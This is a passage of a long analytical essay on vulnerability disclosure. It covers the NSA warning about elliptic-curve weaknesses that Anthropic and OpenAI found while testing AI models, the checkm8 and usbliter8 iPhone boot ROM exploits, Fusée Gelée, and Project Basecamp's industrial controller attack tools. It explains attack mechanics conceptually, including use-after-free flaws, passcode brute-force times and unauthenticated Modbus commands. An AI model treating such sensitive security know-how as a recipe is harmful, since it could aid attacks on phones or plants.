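On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers in a joint statement. They wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. Both companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and adding safeguards so that their models do not help anyone develop similar attacks.

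Anthropic and OpenAI say that the withheld weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers that Anthropic published on November 30. Lattices are the mathematics behind two of those standards, and the papers include a quantum attack on some lattice problems. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), jokes that the attack needs a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) puts its running time at longer than the life of the galaxy.

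Within a week, Anthropic published the lattice attack in full and kept another attack secret. The difference is reasonable, because nobody can use the lattice attack against a real system.

### What the NSA told owners to do

The NSA's guidance, which Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, quotes at length, asks for three main things:

1. List the algorithms that each system uses to agree on keys, sign data and issue certificates. Look for any that the NSA does not approve for national security systems.
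2. Move to the post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA makes digital signatures.
3. Where the new signatures are not yet available, use 3,072-bit RSA or the elliptic curve P-384 as a stopgap. Some old equipment may need 2,048-bit RSA.

The NSA also accepted a hybrid method that combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic curve. The connection stays safe unless an attacker breaks both parts. This partly addresses a concern raised by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The advice surprised him because researchers have studied the new algorithms for less time, which could make them more vulnerable to AI.

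### Guessing the algorithm

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software, published his interpretation on the day of the warning. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for omitted RSA but included all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521. He inferred that 256-bit curves, including the very common P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a much better quantum computer.

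On such a curve, the private key is a large number n. The public key is the sum of n copies of a fixed starting point, using a special rule for addition. A shortcut makes it quick to compute the public key from n, but the best published attack on P-256 needs about 2^128 steps to recover n from the public key.

The NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks. The agency had dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, according to the Reuters report *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (AsiaOne, 2026). A list of unapproved algorithms would have included P-256 anyway. The NSA also had an ordinary reason to press operators in December, because its existing post-quantum rules have a January 1 deadline, as Otto notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

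The stopgaps are more revealing. By the usual estimates, breaking 2,048-bit RSA takes about 2^112 steps, which makes it weaker than P-256 was supposed to be. It is odd to tolerate RSA and tell people to look for P-256, unless someone has found a weakness in P-256. But the NSA may have made the exception for RSA only because some old equipment supports nothing else.

Others relied on more than the NSA's wording. Schneier added to his post that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He warned that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack a real system. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote that it understood there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used system, although nobody had shared the discovery with it.

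The mathematician John D. Cook passed on a more precise rumor, which Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Breaking an N-bit curve now takes about 2^(N/2) steps, and the rumored algorithm would need only 2^(N/3). For P-256, that would reduce the work from 2^128 steps to about 2^85, a factor of seven trillion. P-384 would fall from 2^192 to 2^128, which is the strength P-256 was supposed to have. The rumor fits the NSA's advice, but someone could have invented the formula to match that advice.

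As of December 6, neither the agencies nor the two companies had publicly named an affected algorithm. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warning. Many experts suspect P-256, but most of them started from the same NSA document, so their suspicions are not independent.

### How browsers and certificate providers responded

| Organization | Announced | Change | Target date |
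|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | December 3 | Reject website certificates issued under a CA that uses a P-256 key | March 15, 2027 |
| Mozilla | December 3 | Move Firefox away from certificates that use P-256 | None |
| Cloudflare | December 3 | Complete its own post-quantum migration, previously due in 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Let's Encrypt | December 3 | Offer post-quantum certificates | Early February 2027 |

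The dates come from The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), but Reuters dates the Chrome and Mozilla announcements to December 4. The earlier date seems right, at least for Chrome, because a detailed analysis of its plan was online by early morning on the 4th.

Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries traffic for many websites, attributed its new date to AI-accelerated research. *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026), from the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, also cites the NSA's warning but sets February only as a goal, since browsers have to be ready too. Google's announcement does not mention the discoveries. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, told Reuters that none of this indicated the browser makers believed anyone had a practical attack on P-256.

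The discoverers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also migrating their own systems. They had planned to take several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. A June 2026 executive order gives US government agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for everything else. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST plans to bring forward its dates for retiring the old algorithms.

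### Why replacing an algorithm takes longer than patching

A patched computer is safer even if nobody else installs the patch, but a new algorithm does nothing until the computers at both ends of a connection support it. For certificates, a new algorithm does little until everyone stops accepting the old algorithm.

A browser trusts a website because of a chain of signatures. The key of a root certificate built into the browser signs an intermediate certificate, whose key signs the website's certificate. Anyone who broke the root or intermediate key could forge a certificate for any website, including one that had already switched to stronger cryptography. The forgery would work for as long as browsers accepted the weak key, so browser makers eventually have to reject the old keys, which cuts off every website that has not switched.

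Chrome's plan deals with the CAs' keys first. Hurst estimates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) that about one in four unexpired certificates comes from a CA that uses P-256. Nearly all of these will expire before March 15, so most website owners will get a suitable replacement at a normal renewal. The CAs have the hard task of issuing certificates from new chains in which every key above the website's own is P-384 or RSA. Chrome will not yet check the website's own key. Slightly more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, so rejecting those as well would be far more disruptive.

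P-384 and RSA are only stopgaps, because a large quantum computer would break them too. But post-quantum signatures are much bigger than current ones. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt Wins €1M for Post-Quantum Certificates as It Marks 12 Years* (2026) explains that if CAs simply swapped them in, connections would slow down and some would fail. Let's Encrypt is instead building certificates in which one signature covers a whole batch. Website owners' software must also change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is updating Certbot, a program that renews certificates automatically. Portnoy and Warren (2026) write in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* that it will protect nearly 50 million domains.

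No browser maker sets a deadline for private networks, door locks or factory controllers. The NSA warned its suppliers that equipment bought without post-quantum protection may need costly hardware replacement later.

Earlier changes of algorithm took decades. Bellovin recalls that the NSA urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. In 2015 it told those who had not yet switched to save their money and wait for post-quantum algorithms. NIST published its first standards for post-quantum algorithms in 2024. A company that ignored all of this advice and kept a long RSA key now seems better placed than one that took the NSA's advice and switched to the elliptic curve P-256.

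### Why recorded traffic stays exposed

When a browser connects to a website, the two computers agree on a secret key and encrypt everything else with it. An eavesdropper can record both the agreement and the encrypted traffic. If the agreement relied on a weak curve, someone who later learns the attack can work out the secret key and read the recording. Updating the website does not protect traffic that has already been recorded.

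Signatures do not have this problem. To impersonate a website, an attacker has to forge its certificate while browsers still accept that kind of key, so engineers began with key agreement. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use post-quantum key agreement, though they still use older certificates. Recordings of those connections should stay unreadable even if someone breaks P-256, but that person could read recordings of the other 27% and of most connections from before the change.

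How much this matters depends on how long the information stays sensitive. Bellovin notes that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, but he does not expect to care in 75 years who can read his Amazon purchases. Medical records and the names of informants fall somewhere in between.

Recorded traffic is also the best argument for giving a warning but withholding the method. The warning gives people a reason to stop sending secrets that eavesdroppers could store and read later. Withholding the method delays the decryption of traffic already recorded, which gives some of the secrets in it time to lose their value.

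### Whether the warning buys enough time

Defenders can clearly use the delay from withholding the method. Certificate authorities (CAs) need months to build new certificate chains, and nobody can do much to protect a website while browsers still trust weak CA keys.

However, the delay may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests a high rate of rediscovery. They have not said whether they found the same one. A source told Reuters that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. Ninety days from the December 2 warning is March 2, which is before Chrome's deadline and long before Cloudflare's. A general gap in ability does not show when another lab would look for this particular attack or whether it would succeed, but the dates are a reason to hurry.

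Withholding the algorithm's name is harder to defend. Valsorda formed a detailed guess in less than a day, and a foreign intelligence agency could presumably do the same. Ordinary owners got conflicting advice. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had been briefed, and he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. But the NSA was recommending 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Prince later told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026).

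Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, fears that this confusion will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. He compares the situation to the preparations for the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. The warning also caused an immediate, sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, whose holders prove ownership with 256-bit elliptic-curve keys. Those who sold had no way to judge the danger.

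If the government had named the affected algorithms and kept only the method secret, owners would have known what to replace first. Naming them would also have confirmed to attackers where to look, and might have caused a larger panic in the first few days. But attackers already had a good hint from the NSA's list, and knowing which curve is weak helps very little in working out how to break it.

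### Who knew, and who decided

Cloudflare received a briefing and Mozilla did not, although both have to choose replacement cryptography for their users. The Spectre embargo had similarly favored large companies. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. That also keeps the best-informed experts from correcting mistakes. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he thinks NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government.

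He objects to the NSA because much of the cryptography community distrusts it. The agency protects American secrets but also breaks other people's codes, so it can gain from a weakness that stays secret. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of this one, which only people with access to classified information could answer. The warning went against the agency's interest in secrecy, because it hastened the replacement of any cryptography the NSA might have been exploiting.

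A Reuters report of December 6 made the question of influence more pressing. According to two unnamed sources, as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reprints it, the NSA was considering several rules for AI companies:

- People doing sensitive cryptography work would need US security clearances.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
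- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its requests for comment.

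Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the work instead. Schneier expected OpenAI's pause to help for a few months, until open-source models caught up. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

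A short pause in publishing attacks is easier to justify than a pause in looking for them. People trust a cryptographic algorithm because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. The world is hurrying to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so this is a bad time to stop testing them with the strongest models. Requiring security clearances would make matters worse, since many leading cryptographers are not American. One of Reuters' sources said some of them could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

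### Proving a weakness without revealing it

The public had to take the December warning largely on trust. A discoverer can offer better evidence without publishing the attack.

One option is to have independent experts check the attack. Anthropic showed its lattice results to a panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publishing them. A panel could examine a secret attack under the same conditions and publish only its opinion of the danger.

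The discoverer can also break something that nobody relies on, as Weis did with RSA-896. Someone with a new attack on elliptic curves could solve a public challenge on an unused curve that is smaller than P-256 but still too large for known methods. This works only if the attack is practical to run, and an algorithm can be dangerously weak years before anybody can break it in practice.

A zero-knowledge proof can help when the attack takes too much computation to run. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a color-blind friend thinks they are identical. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped, and the two of you repeat the test. If the balls were identical, your chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would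 be one in 2^20, or about one in a million. Your friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which one is red.

Google's quantum researchers used such a proof in March 2026. They had designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, and estimated that it would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer, and a matter of minutes. No such machine exists, so they could not demonstrate the attack. They published the estimate but kept the design of the central circuit, the sequence of operations that does most of the work, secret. The proof worked roughly like this:

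1. Google published a hash of the secret circuit, which fixed the design without revealing it.
2. A public checking program used the hash to choose random test inputs, so Google could not pick easy ones.
3. Google ran that program on the secret circuit. It checked the circuit's answers and counted the qubits and operations.
4. Special software produced a short proof that the program had accepted a circuit with that hash. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the circuit.

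Random tests can catch even a small error. If a circuit gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

The method depends on the checking program being correct. Within weeks, the security company Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's program and used them to produce an accepted proof that it had a better circuit, although it had no such circuit. Google fixed the bugs. The episode showed that a valid proof can certify a false claim if the program has a flaw, but it did not show that Google's own result was false.

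Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to do something similar, depending on what they found. They would have had to name the algorithm, because a proof has to state what it proves. Owners would not have learned from the proof how soon attackers might catch up, or whether an attack needs only a public key or also thousands of signatures from the same device. But Mozilla and everyone else outside the briefings could have used it to check how much weaker the algorithm had become, without relying on the NSA's word.

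## Publishing a working attack on code fixed in a chip: checkm8

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their attacks to give people time to replace weak cryptography. By contrast, on September 27, 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a working exploit for the boot ROM of hundreds of millions of Apple devices. Boot ROM code is fixed in the chip and cannot be patched, so the exploit still works on those devices.

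### How an iPhone starts

An iPhone loads its software in stages, and each stage checks that Apple signed the next one before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the sequence:

1. The main processor runs the boot ROM, which contains one of Apple's public keys.
2. The boot ROM uses that key to check the signature on iBoot, a program that prepares the phone to run iOS. On phones with an A9 chip or older, another small program comes between the two.
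3. iBoot checks the signature on the kernel and starts it.

These checks stop a thief or malware from replacing iOS with an altered version. But no earlier stage checks the boot ROM, which the phone trusts because nobody can change it. An attacker who takes control of the boot ROM can make it accept an altered iBoot, which can then start an altered kernel.

The boot ROM also helps repair a phone whose software is damaged. In Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode, the phone waits for a computer to send new software over a USB cable. The boot ROM therefore contains code for handling USB messages, and the flaw behind checkm8 is in that code. It is a "use-after-free" flaw, meaning that the code keeps using a piece of memory after marking it as free. If an attacker fills that memory with other data in the meantime, the processor can run the attacker's instructions.

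### What the exploit could do

The exploit works on devices with Apple's A5 to A11 chips, including every iPhone from the 4s (2011) to the X (2017). According to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak on iPhone 4S Through iPhone*, it was the first public boot ROM exploit for an iPhone since 2010. The Hacker News reported that day that the researcher had released it for free "for the benefit of iOS jailbreak and security research community". Jailbreaking means removing Apple's restrictions from a device, usually one's own, to install software or change settings that Apple does not allow.

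An attacker has to have the phone in hand, connect it to a computer and put it into DFU mode. Restarting the phone undoes the attack, because the boot ROM has not changed and goes back to checking signatures. The researcher's word "permanent" caused some confusion about this. Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) first said that the exploit modified the boot ROM, and was later corrected.

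Phones with the newer A12 and A13 chips were safe from checkm8. The exploit combines several bugs, and axi0mX believed that Apple had fixed some of them in those chips, according to iMore's *Checkm8, the iPhone 4s to iPhone X bootrom exploit, explained*. In a December 2019 CERT/CC notice, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion wrote that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity. That advice had been useless for Spectre, but this time unaffected models were on sale.

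### What a passcode still protected

An iPhone encrypts most of its owner's files. From the iPhone 5s onward, decrypting them requires both the passcode and a secret key held in a separate processor called the Secure Enclave. The Secure Enclave also limits how quickly anyone can guess the passcode. Checkm8 takes over only the main processor, so a thief who does not know the passcode still cannot read the encrypted files.

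The iPhone 4s, 5 and 5c have no Secure Enclave, so their owners depend much more on the length of the passcode. Apple designed these phones to take about 80 milliseconds to test each guess. An attacker who uses checkm8 to remove the other limits on guessing could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all six-digit codes in about 22 hours. Trying every six-character combination of lowercase letters and digits would take five and a half years.

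A long passcode is also useful on the later phones, in case someone finds a flaw in the Secure Enclave. In 2020, the Chinese research team Pangu announced such a flaw, which affected several of the same chips.

### Who used it

The evidence is best for companies that help the police get data from phones, because they advertise it. Cellebrite, one of the largest, had added checkm8 to its software by March 12, 2020, less than six months after the release, according to Sensei Enterprises' *Cellebrite Introduces New iPhone Extraction Method* (2020). If the police know the passcode, or the owner never set one, they can copy all the files and stored passwords. Otherwise they can copy only some of the files, as CDRinfo's *iPhone Hacking Firm Cellebrite Updates Tool* explains. Elcomsoft's tool has the same requirement, according to the company's *Forensically Sound checkm8 Based Extraction of iPhone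 5s, 6, 6s and SE*.

The police therefore mainly gained more data from phones they could already unlock. The companies' advertisements do not show how often the police used these tools, or whether they always had a lawful reason.

Owners also used checkm8 to jailbreak their devices. Other developers built it into checkra1n, a jailbreak that works on iOS 12.3 and later, according to SANS, a security training organization. A restart undoes the exploit, so the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and run it again each time. Some people have good reasons to go to this trouble, such as a MacRumors reader who had a jailbroken iPad in the dashboard of a 1981 DeLorean, set to unlock when the key turned. Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* says that checkm8 made years of jailbreaking possible, but gives no number of users.

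Security researchers need a phone without Apple's restrictions to study iOS properly. Malwarebytes expected checkm8 to help researchers find flaws and report them to Apple. A count of the flaws found this way would be better evidence of that benefit than a forecast.

One documented result of checkm8's release was an attack on Macs. From late 2017, Apple built many Macs with a T2 chip, which is related to the A10. The T2 controls how the computer starts and protects its disk encryption keys. In 2020, researchers used checkm8 to take over the T2 through a Mac's USB-C port. The attack did not decrypt the disk, but the researchers warned that an attacker could use the T2 to record the owner's password as they typed it. The list of affected devices that Malwarebytes published on the day of checkm8's release included no Macs, though Malwarebytes called the list incomplete.

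Criminals have at least had the means to use checkm8. Several websites have sold tools based on it that bypass Activation Lock, Apple's feature for making a stolen iPhone useless to anyone else. Some buyers may have bought a used phone whose previous owner forgot to turn the lock off, so sales of these tools do not measure theft.

Malwarebytes speculated in 2019 that some spies might already have the exploit. It added that owners would struggle to notice an attack because iOS lets them see so little of what is running. Because an attacker must have the phone in hand, checkm8 is more useful to a border guard than to a spy in another country.

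### Fusée Gelée: notice to Nvidia and Nintendo

A year and a half before checkm8, Kate Temkin handled a similar flaw differently. The boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra chips, which Nintendo used in its Switch game console, did not properly limit how much data it copied in response to a USB request, so someone holding the console could overwrite its memory and run their own code. Temkin, who belonged to a group that wanted to run homemade games and other software on the Switch, called the exploit Fusée Gelée.

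Temkin told Nvidia before publishing, and other makers that used the chip, including Nintendo, also received the report. In *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Temkin (2018) proposed no solution for devices already sold. Tegra's boot ROM accepts small corrections in the factory, but makers lock this feature before the device leaves. New consoles could still get a correction.

Temkin planned to publish on June 15, 2018, or as soon as another group released an exploit for the same flaw. Team Xecuter had already said it would sell access to a similar exploit. In April, somebody else made the flaw public, and Temkin released the full exploit about seven weeks early. Temkin told The Register (*I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, 2018) that once an exploit for an unpatchable flaw circulates, even in underground forums, the public should know the details.

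By that summer, hobbyists were finding newly made Switches on which Fusée Gelée did not work. Notifying the makers therefore probably helped later buyers, although Nintendo would also have had good reason to fix new consoles after publication. The consoles it had already sold remained vulnerable.

### usbliter8: the next generation of iPhones

On June 18, 2026, the European security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for the boot ROM of the A12 and A13 chips. Replacing an iPhone X with an iPhone 11 had protected users from checkm8, but the iPhone 11 turned out to have an unpatchable boot ROM flaw too. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips still running* (2026) notes that devices with these chips could still run Apple's latest iOS.

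The exploit depends on a bug in the chip's USB controller and a setting in Apple's boot ROM that lets the controller write where it shouldn't. The A14 and later chips appear to configure this correctly. An attacker needs the phone and a small circuit board, and the attack takes less than two seconds, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Secure Enclave still protects the owner's files, although Paradigm Shift warned that control of the boot ROM opens new ways to attack the enclave.

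Paradigm Shift told Apple before publishing. It wrote in *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) that it published the research and code to document the effect of such flaws and show that even recent boot ROMs can have them. It advised owners to move to newer hardware. Apple told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the flaw in newer devices years earlier (*New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*). A day after publication, Apple had issued no security advisory and the flaw had no CVE number.

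The case also offers unusual evidence about secret use. On July 7, Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police forces, sued Paradigm Shift and Mario Del Gaudio, a former Magnet engineer. In the complaint, quoted in 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026), Magnet says that Del Gaudio worked on substantially the same exploit at the company between November 2023 and November 2024. Magnet says that it used the flaw to give customers access to iPhones and that publication made the exploit less valuable, according to Сизов's *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone, звинувачує колишнього працівника за крадіжку секретів* (2026).

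These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. If they are true, Magnet had an exploit at least 19 months before iPhone owners heard of the flaw. That would show that silence about a boot ROM flaw may protect a company's product instead of the phone's owner. It would not show that two teams found the flaw independently, because Magnet accuses Del Gaudio of taking its work to Paradigm Shift. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the exploit offline later in July. By then, people had had about a month to copy it.

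### What private notice about checkm8 could have changed

News reports from the day of the release mention no private warning to Apple about checkm8. A warning could have helped Apple protect phones already sold by limiting what attackers could do after taking over the boot ROM. In September 2020, Apple released iOS 14, which stopped the Secure Enclave on some affected devices from decrypting the owner's files after a start from DFU mode, so people had to remove their passcode before jailbreaking an iPhone 8 or X. With a few months' notice, Apple might have had this protection ready much sooner.

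Apple could also have changed the boot ROM in devices it was still making, as it had done with the iPhone 3GS in 2009. In September 2019, it was still selling the iPhone 8, a new 10.2-inch iPad and an iPod touch, all with vulnerable chips. Redesigning even a small part of a chip takes months, so early notice would have helped if Apple was willing to do the redesign.

Apple may already have known about the bugs. The researcher found the flaw by studying a patch that Apple released in 2018 for iBoot's USB code, and the A12 chip, released that year, was not vulnerable to the exploit. Perhaps Apple did not realize that attackers could combine the bugs in the older boot ROMs, in which case a private demonstration would have shown it. Or perhaps Apple did realize this and judged the risk acceptable. The patch was public, so other people could have found the flaw the same way.

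Apple was also the only company that knew exactly which of its products shared the faulty code. With advance notice, it could have published a full list, including the Macs with T2 chips, on the day of checkm8's release. It might not have done so, since it issued no advisory when usbliter8 came out.

Owners needed a public warning, but not the exploit code, to decide whether to choose a longer passcode or buy a newer phone. Most had little reason to hurry. Thomas Reed, who wrote Malwarebytes' analysis, planned to keep using an iPhone X. Someone who expected the police or a border guard to take their phone had more reason to replace it.

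People used the checkm8 code on their own phones, which makes its release easier to defend than that of the Onity software, which did nothing for hotel guests. But this does not justify publishing without first telling Apple privately. Jailbreak developers usually have a reason to keep a flaw from Apple, because a patch would end the jailbreak. No patch could remove checkm8 from phones already sold, so jailbreakers would have lost little by waiting three months, with Temkin's condition about earlier publication.

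## Publishing attack tools to press owners and makers: Project Basecamp

Many people who used checkm8 wanted more control over a phone they owned, but the tools that Project Basecamp's researchers released in 2012 could take control of equipment in power stations, waterworks and factories. The researchers expected somebody to misuse the tools, but hoped that owners would see how easy an attack was and insist on buying safer equipment.

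### Controllers that obey anyone

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, sturdy computer that runs a machine or part of a plant. It reads sensors, follows a program and switches equipment on or off, usually repeating this cycle many times a second. In a waterworks, the program might start a pump when the water in a tank falls to two meters and stop it at four. An engineer writes the program on an ordinary computer and sends it to the controller over a network.

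Many controllers accept new programs, as well as commands to stop, restart or switch a pump, from anyone who can reach them over that network. Digital Bond, the security company that ran Basecamp, called such products "insecure by design". An attacker can use the controller's intended functions without needing a coding error.

Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common in factories, shows why this is hard to patch. A Modbus command consists mainly of the controller's number, a code for the action (5 switches one output on or off) and some data. The usual form of Modbus has no place for a password or signature, so the controller cannot distinguish an engineer from an intruder. A maker that added either would also have to change everything that sends commands to the controller, including other companies' products.

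GE's D20ME, a controller common in the electricity grid, had a similar problem. GE's setup program ran commands on it through TFTP, a file transfer method that requires no password. An attacker could also use TFTP to retrieve the device's account details. Reid Wightman, who led Basecamp's research, explained that disabling TFTP would break GE's own software.

The D20ME cost about $15,000, according to Threatpost's *(Not) making the grade*. It had a processor from 1987 and an operating system whose support had ended in 1999. According to *Project Basecamp*, by Digital Bond founder Dale Peterson, GE had told customers in September 2010 that it would not address the product's security issues. Peterson pointed out that GE was still selling it.

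### The release on January 19, 2012

Wightman worked with Dillon Beresford, Jacob Kitchel, Ruben Santamarta and two researchers who stayed anonymous. They started with seven devices, but one, a Control Microsystems SCADAPack, stopped working for good early on. The other six were:

- General Electric D20ME
- Koyo DirectLOGIC H4-ES
- Rockwell Automation ControlLogix
- Rockwell Automation MicroLogix
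- Schneider Electric Modicon Quantum
- Schweitzer SEL-2032

Digital Bond's *PLC Security* lists hidden accounts, poorly protected passwords, and ways to replace a controller's program or firmware. The team also found many ordinary coding errors. Santamarta showed that an attacker could stop the ControlLogix with a command in EtherNet/IP, an industrial protocol that many makers use. ICS-CERT (2012), which also handled the ABB flaw, noted that other makers' controllers might therefore have the same weakness, although nobody had yet checked.

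The team presented its results at Digital Bond's S4 conference without first telling the makers or ICS-CERT. On the same day, it released two modules for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made exploits. A user chooses a module, enters the address of a device and runs it. More modules followed in mid-February, including one that could stop a ControlLogix and another that could copy or replace the program on a Modicon Quantum without logging in. Digital Bond also worked with the security company Tenable on plug-ins that let owners check their equipment for the flaws without attacking it.

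### Hoping for another Firesheep

Peterson took the idea from Firesheep, a Firefox extension that Eric Butler released in October 2010. Sites such as Facebook used a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sent unencrypted, to recognize logged-in users. Anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the cookie and use the account. Experts had complained about this weakness for years, but Firesheep let anyone exploit it with a few clicks. People downloaded it more than 129,000 times in just over a day, according to codebutler's *Firesheep, a day later*. In Peterson's account, users' complaints soon led the sites to offer encryption as an option, and to make it the default a few months later.

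Peterson wanted Basecamp to let engineers show their executives an attacker stopping a controller, so that the executives would demand safer products and pay for them. He denied that it was meant to shame makers, since he did not expect shame to change anything. In *GE D20 Fail* (2012), he advised owners to halt new projects that relied on the D20ME and, within about three years, to upgrade or replace the controllers already in use. He wrote that sooner would be better if engineers had enough time to test the replacements, since a botched upgrade could itself disrupt a plant.

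Wightman argued that amateurs who got the tools in 2012 would not know enough about a particular plant to do serious damage, but that in five or ten years hostile governments and other groups might know enough. By then, he said, nothing would stop them unless the controllers had changed. He also had no doubt that several governments had already found the flaws, and guessed that one of their researchers could have done in an hour what took his team 16 hours.

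### Objections to releasing the tools without notice

Threatpost's *More from Basecamp* reports that Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT questioned Peterson at the conference about going public before notifying the makers. In its alert, *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, ICS-CERT warned that the Metasploit modules could let less skilled people attack the D20ME. They could find targets with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, but ICS-CERT noted that owners could also use it to find their own exposed controllers.

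ICS-CERT told owners to isolate their controllers, the same advice it later gave ABB's customers, and was still asking the makers what else might help. With a few weeks' notice, it could have had advice ready for each product.

The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2012) objected on behalf of Koyo and Schweitzer, and especially their customers, that the two makers, assuming nobody had warned them privately, had no chance to correct the defects first. This seems right for the coding errors, which a maker could patch. The objection is weaker for the D20ME, since GE knew of many of the problems and had refused to fix them. But Digital Bond could have told all the makers in the autumn and still released its tools in January.

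Chemical Facility Security News argued that government inspectors should use the tools whenever they checked a power or chemical facility. It also said Basecamp had made attacks much easier for people with little knowledge. The blog's author, who contributed unpaid posts to Digital Bond's website, still thought Peterson deserved criticism for this.

Bob Radvanovsky, a security consultant, tried to reach owners another way. He and Jake Brodsky spent six months searching Shodan and listed more than half a million devices related to control systems. They took the list to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead of publishing it. Radvanovsky told Krebs on Security (2012) that there were safer ways to get owners' attention than publishing their weaknesses, and that regulations could make any change to a plant slow and costly. His list gave attackers no help, but it did not identify most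 of the devices' owners. Many devices were on the networks of ordinary internet providers, so DHS would have had to trace the owners.

### Why Basecamp did not work like Firesheep

A week after the conference, Peterson asked where the outrage was (*2012 Articles*, 2012). Owners and makers were angrier about the disclosure than about the controllers. A blogger who followed the argument wrote in *Project Basecamp* (2012) that owners were more resistant than makers to authentication, which makes a controller check who is sending a command.

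Digital Bond tried again in October 2012, when it published a similar weakness in a software component that 261 manufacturers used. Wightman, who had since left the company, tested two of the affected controllers and could stop both without a password.

About 30 months after releasing the Modicon tools, Dale Peterson had seen no fix from Schneider for the unprotected commands, or announced plan for one. Schneider had just patched an unrelated flaw in the same controllers' web server, but this made little difference because an attacker could still replace the control program directly. Peterson wrote that "Project Basecamp has failed", though he listed a few improvements, including new security features from Siemens and Schweitzer and a newer D20 powerful enough to support some security features. Basecamp may have encouraged these improvements, but it had not tested Siemens products, and Schweitzer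 already had some better products in 2012.

The comparison with Firesheep had been too hopeful. Facebook could protect all its users by changing its own servers, and encryption for websites already existed. A plant's owner had to find a safer controller, which few makers sold, and then stop the process to install it. Facebook's users could also see strangers opening their accounts and complain together, whereas most people who drink a town's water don't know which company made the controller at the waterworks.

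Basecamp helped change what the government called a vulnerability. ICS-CERT had said in 2011 that it would not count a weakness as a vulnerability if it was part of a product's design, but it called such weaknesses vulnerabilities in its announcements about Basecamp. Wightman welcomed the change but noted that ICS-CERT never said it had been wrong.

### OT:ICEFALL and the value of a CVE number

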